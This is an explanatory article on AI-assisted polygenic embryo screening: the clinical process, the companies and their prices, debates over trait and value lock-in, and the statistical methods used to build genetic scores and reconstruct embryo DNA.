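# AI-guided embryo selection and the risk of locking in traits and values

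## How embryos are scored and chosen today

Polygenic embryo screening is a genetic test for embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, software turns the readings into predictions about the future child, and the parents use them to choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. The predictions cover common diseases such as diabetes and breast cancer, and two of the four best-known companies also sell predictions of height and intelligence. The predictions come from statistical models that researchers have fitted, increasingly with machine learning, to the DNA and health records of very large numbers of adults.

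A couple with five frozen embryos might receive a report that lists each embryo's risk of type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia, and perhaps its predicted height and IQ relative to the average. If they want one child, they might choose the embryo that ranks highest and leave the other four frozen, at least for now.

### From egg retrieval to transfer

The process starts as ordinary IVF. The woman takes hormones for some weeks to ripen many eggs at once, and a doctor then collects them in a minor operation. A couple may end up with as many as ten embryos, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a mid-2025 blog post whose author has used tests from two companies, Orchid and Herasight. Many couples get fewer.

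An embryologist fertilises the eggs and grows them in a dish. After five to seven days the surviving embryos are blastocysts, hollow balls of cells whose outer layer, the trophectoderm, will form the placenta. The embryologist removes a few cells from that layer for testing (*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review by Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues; two of its authors work for commercial genetics laboratories). Orchid asks for about five cells, as many as older embryo tests need. Orchid takes one to two weeks to return results, which is too long to keep the embryos in a dish, so the clinic freezes them in the meantime.

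The cells go to a laboratory, usually with blood or saliva from both parents. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* describes the process at Herasight's laboratory in North Carolina, where technicians extract the DNA from the cells, make millions of copies of it, and sequence the copies. Five cells hold very little DNA, and so much copying leaves gaps and errors. Apart from rare new mutations, every stretch of an embryo's DNA is copied from one of the parents. Once software has worked out which stretch the embryo inherited, it can fill in the missing letters from that parent's much cleaner sequence.

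Some laboratories check a fixed set of positions in an embryo's DNA (genotyping), while others read nearly all of it (sequencing). Orchid says it covers more than 99% of the genome. Software from another company, Nucleus, checks more than 7 million positions in each embryo and compares them with patterns learned from over a million people, according to Komando (2026) in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ…*.

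The embryos are then scored, and the couple must decide what "best" means, because no machine can decide that for them. Capalbo and colleagues describe several rules. A couple can take the embryo with the lowest average risk across all the diseases, or give some diseases more weight than others. They can rule out only the embryos with a high risk and pick at random among the rest. They can also treat the scores as information only and let the embryologist choose by appearance, as embryologists did before these scores existed. Each rule may put the same five embryos in a different order. At Orchid, a genetic counsellor talks to the couple before the test and again after the results arrive. The clinic then thaws the chosen embryo and transfers it. If no pregnancy follows, the couple can use the second embryo on the list.

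### What a polygenic score is

Any two people have the same DNA letters at the great majority of positions. A place where people differ is called a DNA variant, and the versions found there are its alleles. For instance, some copies of the genome may have an A where others have a G. People inherit one copy of nearly every stretch of DNA from each parent, so they carry a given allele zero, one or two times.

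A polygenic score adds up the small estimated effects of many such variants. The formula is $S = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the number of copies of an allele (0, 1 or 2) and $w_i$ is its estimated effect per copy. Suppose three variants affect height, with weights of +0.3 cm, +0.1 cm and −0.2 cm. An embryo with two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third scores 0.6 + 0 − 0.2 = +0.4 cm. Another with zero, one and one scores 0 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 cm. The first should grow half a centimetre taller, all else being equal. Real scores work the same way but use thousands of variants, sometimes more than a million.

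The weights come from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which test DNA variants one at a time for association with a trait in a large sample. Capalbo and colleagues stress that most of the variants in a score do not themselves cause the trait. They sit close to the real cause on the chromosome and tend to be inherited with it.

Some statistical vocabulary is unavoidable from here on. The standard deviation measures how widely a trait is spread around its average. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points by design, so about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect lockstep), or down to −1 if one falls as the other rises. The square of the correlation between a score and a trait is the share of variance explained, the usual yardstick for scores. (Variance is simply the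 standard deviation squared.)

The share of variance that a score explains is easy to overrate. If a score correlated 0.4 with IQ, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would explain 16% of the variance. Among people with the same score, IQ would still have a standard deviation of about 13.7 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. Knowing someone's score would therefore narrow a guess at their IQ only slightly.

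Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. It limits how much of that variation any DNA score can explain, and current disease scores explain far less than that limit. It does not measure how much of one person's height or intelligence comes from genes, and it can change when the environment does. If a country gave all its children equally good schooling, schooling would no longer contribute to differences in exam results, so the heritability of those results would rise even though no one's DNA had changed.

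For diseases, the software converts the score into a probability. Capalbo and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 10% of people. Someone whose score indicates triple the average risk has a 30% chance of getting the disease, so they will probably not get it.

Embryos from the same couple get different scores because each parent has two copies of every stretch of DNA but passes on only one, and the body shuffles the copies anew for each egg and sperm. If the mother carries an A and a G at some position, each embryo has an equal chance of getting either from her. If she carries two As, every embryo gets an A from her, so her DNA at that position creates no difference between them. The embryos' scores therefore vary around the average of their parents' scores, but less than strangers' scores do. For a score that simply adds effects, in a population where people do not pair up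 by that score, the variance among full siblings is half the variance in the population, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 times as large. A couple with five embryos is choosing from this narrower range, and no embryo can have an allele that neither parent has, except through a new mutation.

### Tests and techniques that are easy to confuse with it

Clinics were testing embryos long before polygenic scores existed. The most familiar test counts chromosomes. An embryo with an extra or missing chromosome often fails to implant or is miscarried, and some that survive have conditions such as Down syndrome. Clinics run this test mainly to shorten the wait for a lasting pregnancy.

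Single-gene testing looks for a known variant with a large effect, for example when both members of a couple carry a variant for cystic fibrosis. These variants are usually rare, researchers understand at least part of how they cause disease, and a child born from an embryo with the harmful combination has a moderate to very high chance of becoming ill. Clinics also use single-gene tests to screen for some variants that greatly raise the risk of common diseases, such as harmful variants in *BRCA1*, which are linked to breast and ovarian cancer. But most people who get a common disease carry no such variant, and polygenic scores are meant to estimate the inherited risk that single-gene tests miss.

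Companies now tend to deliver results for specific DNA faults and forecasts of disease risk together. Orchid's sample report shows "Not Detected" for hereditary cancers and birth defects and, a few lines further down, "Normal Risk" for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and "Elevated Risk" for bipolar disorder. "Not Detected" means the laboratory looked for particular faults in the DNA and did not find them, while the risk levels are statistical forecasts. A couple could easily trust both equally.

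Another source of confusion is that "AI embryo selection" also refers to software that grades pictures of embryos. *Time-Lapse AI Model Enhances IVF Embryo Selection*, a post on the chip maker NVIDIA's blog, describes BELA, one such system from Weill Cornell Medicine. Researchers trained it on more than 2,800 time-lapse sequences of embryos. It uses the images and the mother's age to estimate whether an embryo has the normal number of chromosomes. Given one normal and one abnormal embryo, it ranks the normal one higher about 82% of the time. That may help a clinic achieve a pregnancy, but BELA does not predict whether the child will be tall or get diabetes.

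The screening services described here can only select among embryos produced from a couple's own genes, and they leave the embryos' DNA unchanged. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

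### The companies, their menus and their prices

Genomic Prediction was the first company to offer polygenic embryo screening. According to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*, a web guide to fertility treatment, the company launched in 2019 and around 150 clinics offer its test. In 2021, it announced the first baby born after polygenic screening. It sells disease scores and an "embryo health score" that combines them into one number. According to Astral Codex Ten, it charged $3,250 for five embryos in mid-2025.

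Orchid followed in 2023. It also limits its screening to health, and charges $2,500 per embryo, or $12,500 for a couple with five embryos. Its website advertises screening for more than 1,700 diseases but lists polygenic scores for only 21 conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, coronary artery disease, and type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

For some years the companies chose not to predict height and intelligence, although they had the technical means. Once a laboratory has an embryo's DNA on file, predicting another trait takes only another set of weights. In June 2025, for example, Nucleus Genomics arranged for Genomic Prediction's customers to forward their raw data, and Nucleus computed the scores that Genomic Prediction would not. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, a hostile essay, lists intelligence, longevity, body mass index, baldness, eye colour,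 hair colour and left-handedness among the traits on offer, for $5,999. In December 2026 the tests covered about 2,000 hereditary diseases as well as height, body mass index, hair and eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

The price of Nucleus's service has varied. Astral Codex Ten listed it at $9,249 in mid-2025, NDTV's *Controversy Erupts As US Startup Offers Opportunity To 'Genetically Optimise' Future Babies* at $8,999 for up to 20 embryos, and Komando at about $6,000 in November 2026. A larger package, IVF+, includes full DNA scans of both parents and up to 20 embryos and costs $30,000, according to CBS News' *Nucleus Genomics CEO explains how "genetic optimization" tools help parents select traits*. Nucleus has also had more public trouble over its promises than other companies. The Biotech Times' *NAD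 recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the US advertising watchdog found in September 2026 that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy, and that Nucleus will appeal the ruling.

Herasight launched publicly a few weeks after Nucleus, offering disease scores and predictions of height, body mass index, longevity and IQ. It was by far the most expensive of the four, at $53,250 in mid-2025. Its current price is less clear. NPR gave $50,000 as the highest price on the market in May 2026, while a podcast episode about Herasight from November is titled *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026).

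All these sums are on top of the cost of IVF itself. Strong Fertility Center's *IVF Costs* gives $9,790 for a first cycle at a university clinic in Rochester, New York, including one egg retrieval and up to two transfers. Astral Codex Ten uses $15,000 as its American figure. Couples who need IVF anyway pay only the extra, but a fertile couple who want the scores must pay for both, and the woman must go through hormone treatment and surgery she could have avoided.

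### How many people use it

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the children born after polygenic embryo screening. The available figures come from the companies and do not fit together well. In 2024, Capalbo and colleagues put Genomic Prediction's customers in the low hundreds of couples, with a few reported births. A year later, the company's chief scientific officer, Nathan Treff, told the Wall Street Journal that it had screened 120,000 embryos and supplied disease scores for roughly 5,000 of them, or about 4%, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Assuming five embryos per couple, those 5,000 embryos would have come from about a thousand couples.

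In May 2026 the companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and had helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, told CBS News of "thousands of families", but it is unclear whether he was including adults who bought the genetic tests Nucleus sold before it turned to embryos. The service is spreading through clinics. Nucleus Genomics' *Fertility Institute of Hawaii Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network* (2026) announces a partnership with the largest IVF practice in Hawaii.

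Even by generous estimates, very few US births follow polygenic screening. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, of which about 2%, or 72,000, result from IVF. If as many as 500 babies a year were born after polygenic screening, they would make up about one in 7,000 births overall and 0.7% of IVF births.

Each of these choices concerns one family and one child. If millions of parents mostly favoured the same traits over many generations, would the result bind people who had no part in choosing, or could they still change it?

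## What lock-in means and how embryo selection might lead to it

People who study the very long run use "lock-in" to mean an outcome that later generations are stuck with. They apply the term to things as different as a keyboard layout and a billion-year dictatorship, so whether embryo selection could cause lock-in depends on the definition.

### Definitions of lock-in

Formation Research's *What is Lock-In?* gives the loosest definition, in which a feature of the world is locked in if it stays the same, within some margin of error, for a long time. The group accepts that the Great Wall of China and the pyramids then count as lock-ins, and deals with this by sorting lock-ins into positive, neutral and negative ones and concentrating on the negative. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, uses the term much more narrowly, for key facts about a society, such as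 who holds power or which religion dominates, that stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill sees a problem with defining lock-in by stability. A loose standard of stability counts too much as lock-in, while a strict one excludes a society trapped forever in a cycle of boom and bust, because it keeps changing. The best definition he knows comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. On their definition, a feature becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less so afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a serious chance.

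Left-handedness, one of the traits the companies offer to select for, is a harmless example. Suppose the share of left-handers in the year 3000 could now plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and a century of selection narrows that range to 1–2%. (Both ranges are invented.) Left-handedness has then locked in at a low level, even if the share still varies from decade to decade.

MacAskill concedes that this definition draws no clear line between "notable" uncertainty and the ordinary kind, so lock-in is a matter of degree. Uncertainty can also fall because forecasters learn something. If a new theory showed that the share of left-handers was always going to settle at 10%, the range of plausible outcomes would shrink, but no event would have locked anything in.

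Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also define global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside it. The definition covers only powerful actors, so it would not apply if a billion ordinary people came to share the same values while their rulers kept disagreeing and changing their minds.

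Embryo selection acts on traits first, so it is useful to distinguish trait lock-in from value lock-in. Trait lock-in is a large, lasting narrowing of the range of traits a population is likely to have in future. Value lock-in is the same kind of narrowing in the values that people with power are likely to hold. Either can happen without the other. A population could become uniformly tall and still disagree about religion and taxes. A constitution can preserve values for centuries without embryo selection, and MacAskill suggests that the American one has done so for over 250 years.

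### MacAskill's three conditions

MacAskill wants to answer people who think that the effects of anything we do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will eventually disappear. He therefore needs effects that meet three conditions. They must be path-dependent, meaning that they could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently. They must be extremely persistent, lasting for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future. And they must be predictable, meaning that knowing about them should change our estimate of how good the distant future will be.

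The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of path dependence, but a shaky one. It supposedly survives because everyone learned it rather than because it is good. A commenter on Formation Research's piece points out that nobody has proved QWERTY inferior, and cites a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stuck with a worse product and found none. People may be better at abandoning bad standards than the theory of lock-in implies, at least when they can see that an alternative is better.

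Few effects of embryo selection would pass MacAskill's test of persistence. A change that lasted twenty generations, or roughly 500 years, would matter enormously to the people living with it but would still be too brief by his standard. His condition of predictability would exclude even some permanent changes. If selection permanently reduced the variety of human heights, the change would fail this condition unless someone could say whether it made the future better or worse. It could still be trait lock-in, which requires a large and lasting narrowing but doesn't require anyone to judge whether the narrowing is good.

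### What cannot change, what will not, and what just takes a while

In everyday use, lock-in means a state that nobody can escape. MacAskill thinks this definition leaves out some of the most important cases, in which powerful people could change course at any time but never do.

A genetic change would be irreversible if an allele disappeared from all living people and no laboratory had a record of it. If a laboratory did have the sequence, heritable editing might one day restore the allele, and whether it stayed lost would then depend on whether anyone wanted it back. People might also be able to reverse a change but not do so. For example, every couple in a country might be free to ignore the intelligence score, yet nearly all of them might rank their embryos by it, generation after generation, because they expect everyone else to.

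Other effects last a long time without locking anything in. Children born from selected embryos in 2030 may still be alive in 2110, with the same DNA. But their own children's DNA will depend on the other parent and on whether they choose to select embryos.

### Four cases

Suppose a couple picks the embryo with the highest height score, and the child grows up 3 cm taller (an illustrative figure) than an average embryo of theirs would have. The child had no say in the choice and cannot reverse it, but its effect on the population is negligible. If the child has children with someone of average genetic height, they will inherit on average 1.5 cm of the extra height, and the grandchildren half of that. One family's choice does not noticeably narrow anyone's future, so this is neither trait lock-in nor value lock-in.

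If a family selects embryos for height over five generations but always marries outsiders of average height, its total gain is less than twice the gain from one generation. Suppose the family starts out average and selection adds 3 cm in each generation. Each marriage halves the family's lead before selection adds another 3 cm, so the lead is 3 cm after one generation, 4.5 after two, 5.25 after three, and about 5.8 after five. It can never pass 6 cm, however long the family keeps selecting. If the family stops after five generations, five more generations of marriage to outsiders reduce the lead to about 2 millimetres.

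An evolutionary psychologist makes the same point about ruling families in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an online forum discussion. A dictator may want his dynasty to rule forever, but the plan almost always fails within a few generations because of the shuffling of genes, bad choices of spouse and regression to the mean (the tendency of parents with extreme traits to have children with less extreme ones).

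If the family marries only into families that select in the same way, nothing halves its lead, and five generations of 3 cm add up to 15 cm, provided the gain per generation does not shrink. *Downside risks of genomic selection*, a catalogue of possible dangers by the blogger tsvibt (2022), includes "runaway assortative mating", in which people with selected genes have children less and less often with anyone else. Tsvibt thinks the benefits of genomic selection may outweigh the risks. A group of families could keep a large lead this way only if it stayed closed to outsiders.

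Families might also try to pass on their opinions. In the comments on *Genomic emancipation*, a LessWrong essay in favour of letting parents make genetic choices, one reader feared that parents would select children who share their values, and that those children would do the same with their own children, eventually producing a generation that serves its founders' agenda. The reader later called such lineages very unlikely, but still objected to parents shaping their children's values at all.

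If couples across a country reject embryos with a certain allele until nobody there carries it, later couples can't choose it. This loss is close to irreversible within the country, though immigrants may bring the allele back. If the allele vanished worldwide, only a new mutation or heritable editing could restore it.

But losing an allele need not lock in a trait. Thousands of variants affect height, and a population that lost one of them would have almost the same range of heights. The loss matters more when a single allele has an important effect, such as the sickle-cell variant, which protects against malaria when a person has one copy. tsvibt suspects that some of the risks to the gene pool become serious only if most people use strong forms of selection for several generations, but has not checked the mathematics. Losing an allele is not obviously connected to value lock-in.

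In a 2008 book chapter, which he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, the economist Bryan Caplan described how a state might select for obedience. A cautious regime might bar people with a genetic tendency towards critical thinking from the ruling party. A bolder one might take over reproduction and raise loyal citizens in state orphanages. Before long, Caplan argues, a secret sceptic would have almost no chance of rising to the top and changing the system.

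This case fits the definition of value lock-in best, because it narrows the values of the people who hold power. The officials could reverse the policy next year, but they have chosen successors who will not want to, so the lock-in would last even if DNA were easy to change. The weak point is the technology. In the thread about genetic choice, *Genomic emancipation*'s author replies that nobody knows how to make a child "super obedient", and that it may not be possible in the foreseeable future.

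### Doubts about value lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that anything now in view would stop values from changing. MacAskill had argued that AGI systems could live forever and preserve their makers' values. Hanson replies that living forever is not enough, because firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal and their values often change greatly. For values to freeze, some power would have to keep its own values fixed, take over the world, and stop everyone else from deviating. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, and he expects no such freeze soon in a world of many competing groups.

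However, he does not think competition guarantees variety. In a stable world, it might eventually make the values that compete best the most common. He guesses this would happen much faster if people gave a central authority the power to regulate competition, and he worries that MacAskill's proposals for limiting competition would give an authority that power. The same worry would apply to a world body that told parents which embryos to prefer.

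MacAskill answers the general point by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. He thinks the things that have kept history changing could stop. Rulers die, they cannot fix their successors' values, new inventions upset their plans, and rivals attack them. Advanced technology might remove each of these obstacles. A regime could also secure its position forever in stages, by securing ten years, using them to secure another twenty, and using those to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

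Most of this reply relies on conditions that embryo selection cannot create. Selection does not make rulers immortal or eliminate their rivals, and the children it produces still grow up among people who disagree with their parents. Even Karnofsky, who finds lock-in plausible, accepts that competition between societies could prevent it. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against the idea that parents choosing freely in many countries would be enough to lock in the world's values, but much weaker against the idea that a government that has already beaten its rivals could use selection to stay in power.

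MacAskill counts the power to choose the preferences of one's offspring among the forces for stability. Some people think it would have the opposite effect. They see designing children as a faster form of evolution, in which different groups would take their descendants in different directions and any group that froze its values would lose to those that could still adapt. tsvibt adds that schools, courts and other institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change in people could make those institutions work badly or collapse, at least for a while.

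The evolutionary psychologist on the forum makes the strongest version of the instability objection. The psychologist argues that an oppressive AI with fixed values would be vulnerable because the people under it would eventually stumble on ways around it. If it changed its values to keep up, its rule would no longer be permanent in the relevant sense. The same dilemma seems to apply to a human regime.

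A participant in the same discussion replied that technology could outpace biological change. A world government might engineer people to be more docile, and that docility could perpetuate itself. Or it might develop surveillance good enough that slow changes in its subjects would make no difference. He pointed out that multicellular animals have controlled their own cells for hundreds of millions of years, with cancer as an occasional failure. But he did not think permanent totalitarianism was very plausible with present technology. The psychologist also wondered why such a powerful regime would breed docile people when it could have machines do the work.

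The instability objection is strongest over very long periods. The psychologist asked for a plausible way in which oppression could last more than a hundred generations, which is at least 2,000 years. Someone worried about the next ten generations can accept everything he says about evolution and still be worried. Early upheaval doesn't rule out later lock-in either, since the groups that changed fastest might win and then prevent further change. Whether they could keep preventing it depends, as in Hanson's argument, on whether any serious rivals survive.

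### The argument in five premises

The case that ordinary parents' choices could lead to lock-in has five premises:

1. Polygenic scores let parents shift their children's traits in a predictable direction.
2. Many parents' choices favour the same contested ideals.
3. The shifts build up from one generation to the next.
4. The shifts reach people's values.
5. Later generations cannot reverse the shifts, or will not.

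Trait lock-in requires premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. Value lock-in also requires premise 4, and the shift must affect the values of people with power. Caplan's obedient state does not require premise 2, because one government's choice replaces the agreement of millions of parents. It still requires the other premises, including a score that predicts obedience.

Whether the shifts build up (premise 3) depends on how many parents select and how similar their choices are (premise 2). The family that married outsiders could never double its first gain, while families that married other selecting families kept adding to theirs. If few parents select, or if half want a bold child and half a cautious one, the average may barely change even when the scores work well.

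Caplan expects parents' wishes to be about as diverse as the parents themselves, and predicts a "healthier, smarter, better-looking version of the diverse world of today". His forecast partly supports the opposing view, since it has everyone changing in the same direction on health, intelligence and looks. *Genomic emancipation* reports that plenty of people are lukewarm about raising their future child's intelligence, or even against it. This evidence comes only from people one advocate has met, but it is a reason not to assume that parents would agree even on the trait that gets the most attention.

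tsvibt describes how parents might converge without sharing an ideal. Once genes become a move in a competition for money or power, parents may select for whatever wins, perhaps single-mindedness or a talent for manipulation, and arrive at a world that none of them wanted. Making a trait easy to select may also lead a society to prize it more than it should. If parents could reliably buy intelligence, they might put less effort into raising children to be good.

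The dispute over premise 5 was sharpest in the thread about *Genomic emancipation*. The worried reader wrote that values installed in the genes would be extremely difficult to remove. The essay's author replied that if parents can move a future child's trait from one level to another, moving it back is usually about as easy. The reader answered that people both selected and raised to hold certain values might refuse to change, and might insist on the same values for their own children. The author's reply is good on the technical question, if the alleles for the old level still exist, but it does not establish whether the people making the next choice would want to go back.

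## How a genetic score is learned from data

The first of the five premises was that parents can use scores to shift a trait in a predictable direction. Whether this is true depends on the weights $w_i$ in the score $S = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Statisticians estimate these weights from data on large numbers of adults, because no laboratory measures them directly.

### From a biobank to raw associations

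The data usually come from a biobank, a research collection of volunteers' DNA and health records. UK Biobank, one of the most heavily used, covers about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69. A typical study reads each person's DNA at 500,000 to a million positions, according to Capalbo and colleagues. Software then predicts the letters at millions of other positions from nearby letters that were read.

For each variant $j$, a GWAS fits the regression

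$$y = a + b_j x_j + (\text{age, sex and ancestry terms}) + e$$

where $y$ is the trait, $x_j$ is the number of copies of the allele, and $e$ is everything the regression leaves out. The number of interest is $b_j$, the average difference in the trait that goes with one extra copy. For a disease, the regression estimates a change in the odds instead.

Most of these effects are tiny, so estimating them takes very large samples. Suppose an allele makes up half the copies in the population, and height has a standard deviation of 6.5 cm among people of the same sex. With 5,000 people, the typical random error in $b_j$ is about 0.13 cm, which is larger than most real effects. With 500,000 people, it falls to 0.013 cm. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* reports that the largest height GWAS covered 5.4 million people and found more than 12,000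 associated variants.

The ancestry terms address a different kind of error, which a larger sample does not fix. Suppose northerners in a country grow taller because they eat better, and an allele with no effect on height happens to be more common in the north. In a naive regression, the allele would appear to increase height. Researchers therefore calculate principal components, numbers that place each person along the main lines of genetic difference in the sample, and adjust for them. The height study adjusted for 40 of them, along with age and sex, before estimating any weights. This adjustment removes broad regional patterns well but can miss finer ones, such as differences between neighbouring villages or social classes.

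### Why neighbouring variants cause double counting

Parents pass on DNA in long pieces, so people who carry a particular allele tend to carry particular alleles next to it as well. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium. It means that a variant with no effect of its own will show an association if it sits near one that has an effect. In standardised units, and ignoring random error, the raw associations are

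$$b = R\beta$$

where $\beta$ holds the effects of all the variants considered together and $R$ is the table of correlations between them.

Take three invented variants. Each copy of A adds 0.30 cm to height. B does nothing, but it is A's neighbour, equally common and correlated 0.9 with it, so the GWAS gives it a raw association of 0.27 cm. C sits on another chromosome and adds 0.40 cm. A couple has two embryos:

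| | Copies of A | Copies of B | Copies of C | Score from raw associations | Score from corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 cm | 0.30 cm |
| Embryo 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 cm | 0.40 cm |

Using the raw associations counts A's effect nearly twice and ranks the wrong embryo first. With a million variants, the same mistake would happen all over the genome.

Solving the equation for $\beta$ would fix the problem in principle, but $R$ is enormous, and many neighbouring variants are so nearly identical that small random errors in $b$ become large errors in $\beta$. The simplest workaround is to keep one variant from each group of close neighbours, drop those with weak associations, and use the raw values in $b$ for the rest. This prevents most double counting but discards information.

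### From associations to weights

The lasso, a form of penalised regression, fits all the variants at once and charges a price for every weight that is not zero. It chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_n \Big(y_n - \sum_j x_{nj}\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The first part is the squared prediction error over everyone in the sample, and the second is the penalty. In the example, once A has a weight, B adds almost nothing to the prediction, so the lasso will usually set B's weight to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer variants in the score.

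Researchers pick $\lambda$ by testing on people left out of the fitting. *Univariate-guided sparse regression for Biobank-scale high-dimensional omics data* follows the usual routine with 336,442 UK Biobank participants and about 1.08 million variants, using 70% of the people for fitting, 10% for choosing settings, and 20% for the final test. Its version of the lasso kept fewer variants than rival methods, with similar accuracy.

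The lasso needs each participant's own data. Biobanks restrict access to that data but release GWAS results much more freely. *LDpred2* (Privé, Arbel and Vilhjálmsson, 2020) introduced a method that works from those results and a table of correlations between variants. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with an assumption about what effects are likely and revises it using the data. The assumption has two settings, the share $p$ of variants that have any effect and the heritability $h^2$ that all the variants explain together. If there are a million variants, $p$ is 1% and $h^2$ is 0.5, then 10,000 variants have effects, and each explains 0.005% of the variance on average. An automatic option, LDpred2-auto, estimates both settings from the data, and *Inferring disease architecture and predictive ability with LDpred2-auto* (Privé, Albiñana and colleagues, 2023) tested how well it does so.

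The practical result is shrinkage. For a single variant with no neighbours, and with a bell-curve assumption about its effect, the revised weight is

$$w = b \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of effects expected in advance and $s$ is the random error in $b$. If the GWAS finds 0.3 cm, and $\sigma$ and $s$ are both 0.1 cm, the weight is 0.15 cm. The method halves the estimate because an effect that looks so large is probably part luck. Larger samples reduce $s$, and the weight moves back towards what the GWAS found.

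Before it uses the data, LDpred2 gives every variant the same chance of affecting the trait. But some variants alter a protein, others lie in stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off, and many lie in DNA with no known function. *Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents SBayesRC, a newer Bayesian method that uses 96 labels describing such differences, called functional annotations. These can raise or lower both the chance that a variant has an effect and the likely size of that effect.

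In tests on 28 traits, adding the annotations to a score with about one million variants improved its accuracy by 3.2%. Increasing the number of variants to seven million without annotations improved it by 2.8%. Doing both improved it by 14.2%, far more than the two separate gains combined. These gains are relative, so a score that explained 10% of the variance would explain about 11.4% with both changes. The combination probably helps more because the smaller set often lacks the variant that affects the trait, so the score relies on a nearby variant with the wrong annotation. Scores built with this method from GWAS results on 700,000 people explained 40% of the variance in height and 16% in body mass index in a separate Dutch cohort.

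Some of the scores on sale come from a similar process. According to Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, the company combined results from UK Biobank, FinnGen in Finland and the Million Veteran Program in the United States, used functional annotations, and produced about 7.3 million weights for each of 17 diseases. Its diabetes data included roughly 250,000 patients and 1.5 million people without the disease. Products differ greatly in how many variants they use. When Herasight examined five customer reports from its competitor Nucleus, dated up to June 2025, it found an ADHD score with 12 variants and a Parkinson's score with 50.

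### Reading the embryo's DNA

Calculating a score also requires the embryo's allele counts. Copying the DNA from a few cells can lose one of the two alleles at a position, so an embryo with an A and a G appears to have two As. Until recently, companies dealt with this by sending the cells to one of a few specialised laboratories.

Herasight's *ImputePGTA* describes a way to instead use the routine chromosome test that American clinics already run in about 60% of IVF cycles. The test's usual coverage is 0.002 to 0.004, so it reads at most about one DNA letter in 250. A good sequence of an adult's genome has a coverage of 30, or about 7,500 times as much data.

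The method works out which of the parents' copies the embryo inherited, then fills the gaps from the parents' genomes. At any position there are four possible combinations, each pairing one of the mother's two copies with one of the father's two. The combination changes only where a parent's two copies swapped pieces as the egg or sperm formed, which happens a few dozen times across the genome. A single letter from the embryo that matches only one of the mother's copies is therefore evidence that the embryo inherited that copy for a long stretch on either side. The software, a hidden Markov model, moves along each chromosome and calculates the probability of each combination from the scattered letters and the rarity of swaps.

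Most errors come from the parents' sequence data. Ordinary sequencing shows that the mother has an A and a G at one position and a C and a T at the next, but not which letters sit on the same copy. Software has to infer this, and it sometimes switches from one copy to the other partway along. Each mistake looks like a swap between the parent's two copies that never happened. Sequencing the parents in longer pieces helps because one piece covers several variants. In Herasight's tests, the correlation between reconstructed and true allele counts rose from 0.92 with short pieces alone to 0.96 with long pieces added, and to 0.99 when two grandparents' DNA was also available. The method can't detect new mutations in the embryo.

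Evidence from real families is limited. Herasight compared six embryos' reconstructed genomes with the DNA of the children they became, but only two of the six had the sparse data that clinics now usually produce. The disease scores for those two were off by 0.16 standard deviations on average, according to the company's technical preprint, also titled *ImputePGTA*. The data for the other four came from an older test that reads more positions, and their scores were off by only 0.023. An error of 0.16 could easily reverse the ranking of two embryos whose scores nearly tie, but it would rarely do so for two that are a full standard deviation apart. The company estimates that the error reduces the expected gain from selection by 5–10%, so a gain of 3 cm in height would fall to between 2.7 and 2.85 cm.

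If that holds up in more families, reading the embryo's DNA would add little error compared with the score's weights. There would also be one less practical obstacle to wide use, because clinics would need no new laboratory procedure.

### What "AI" means here

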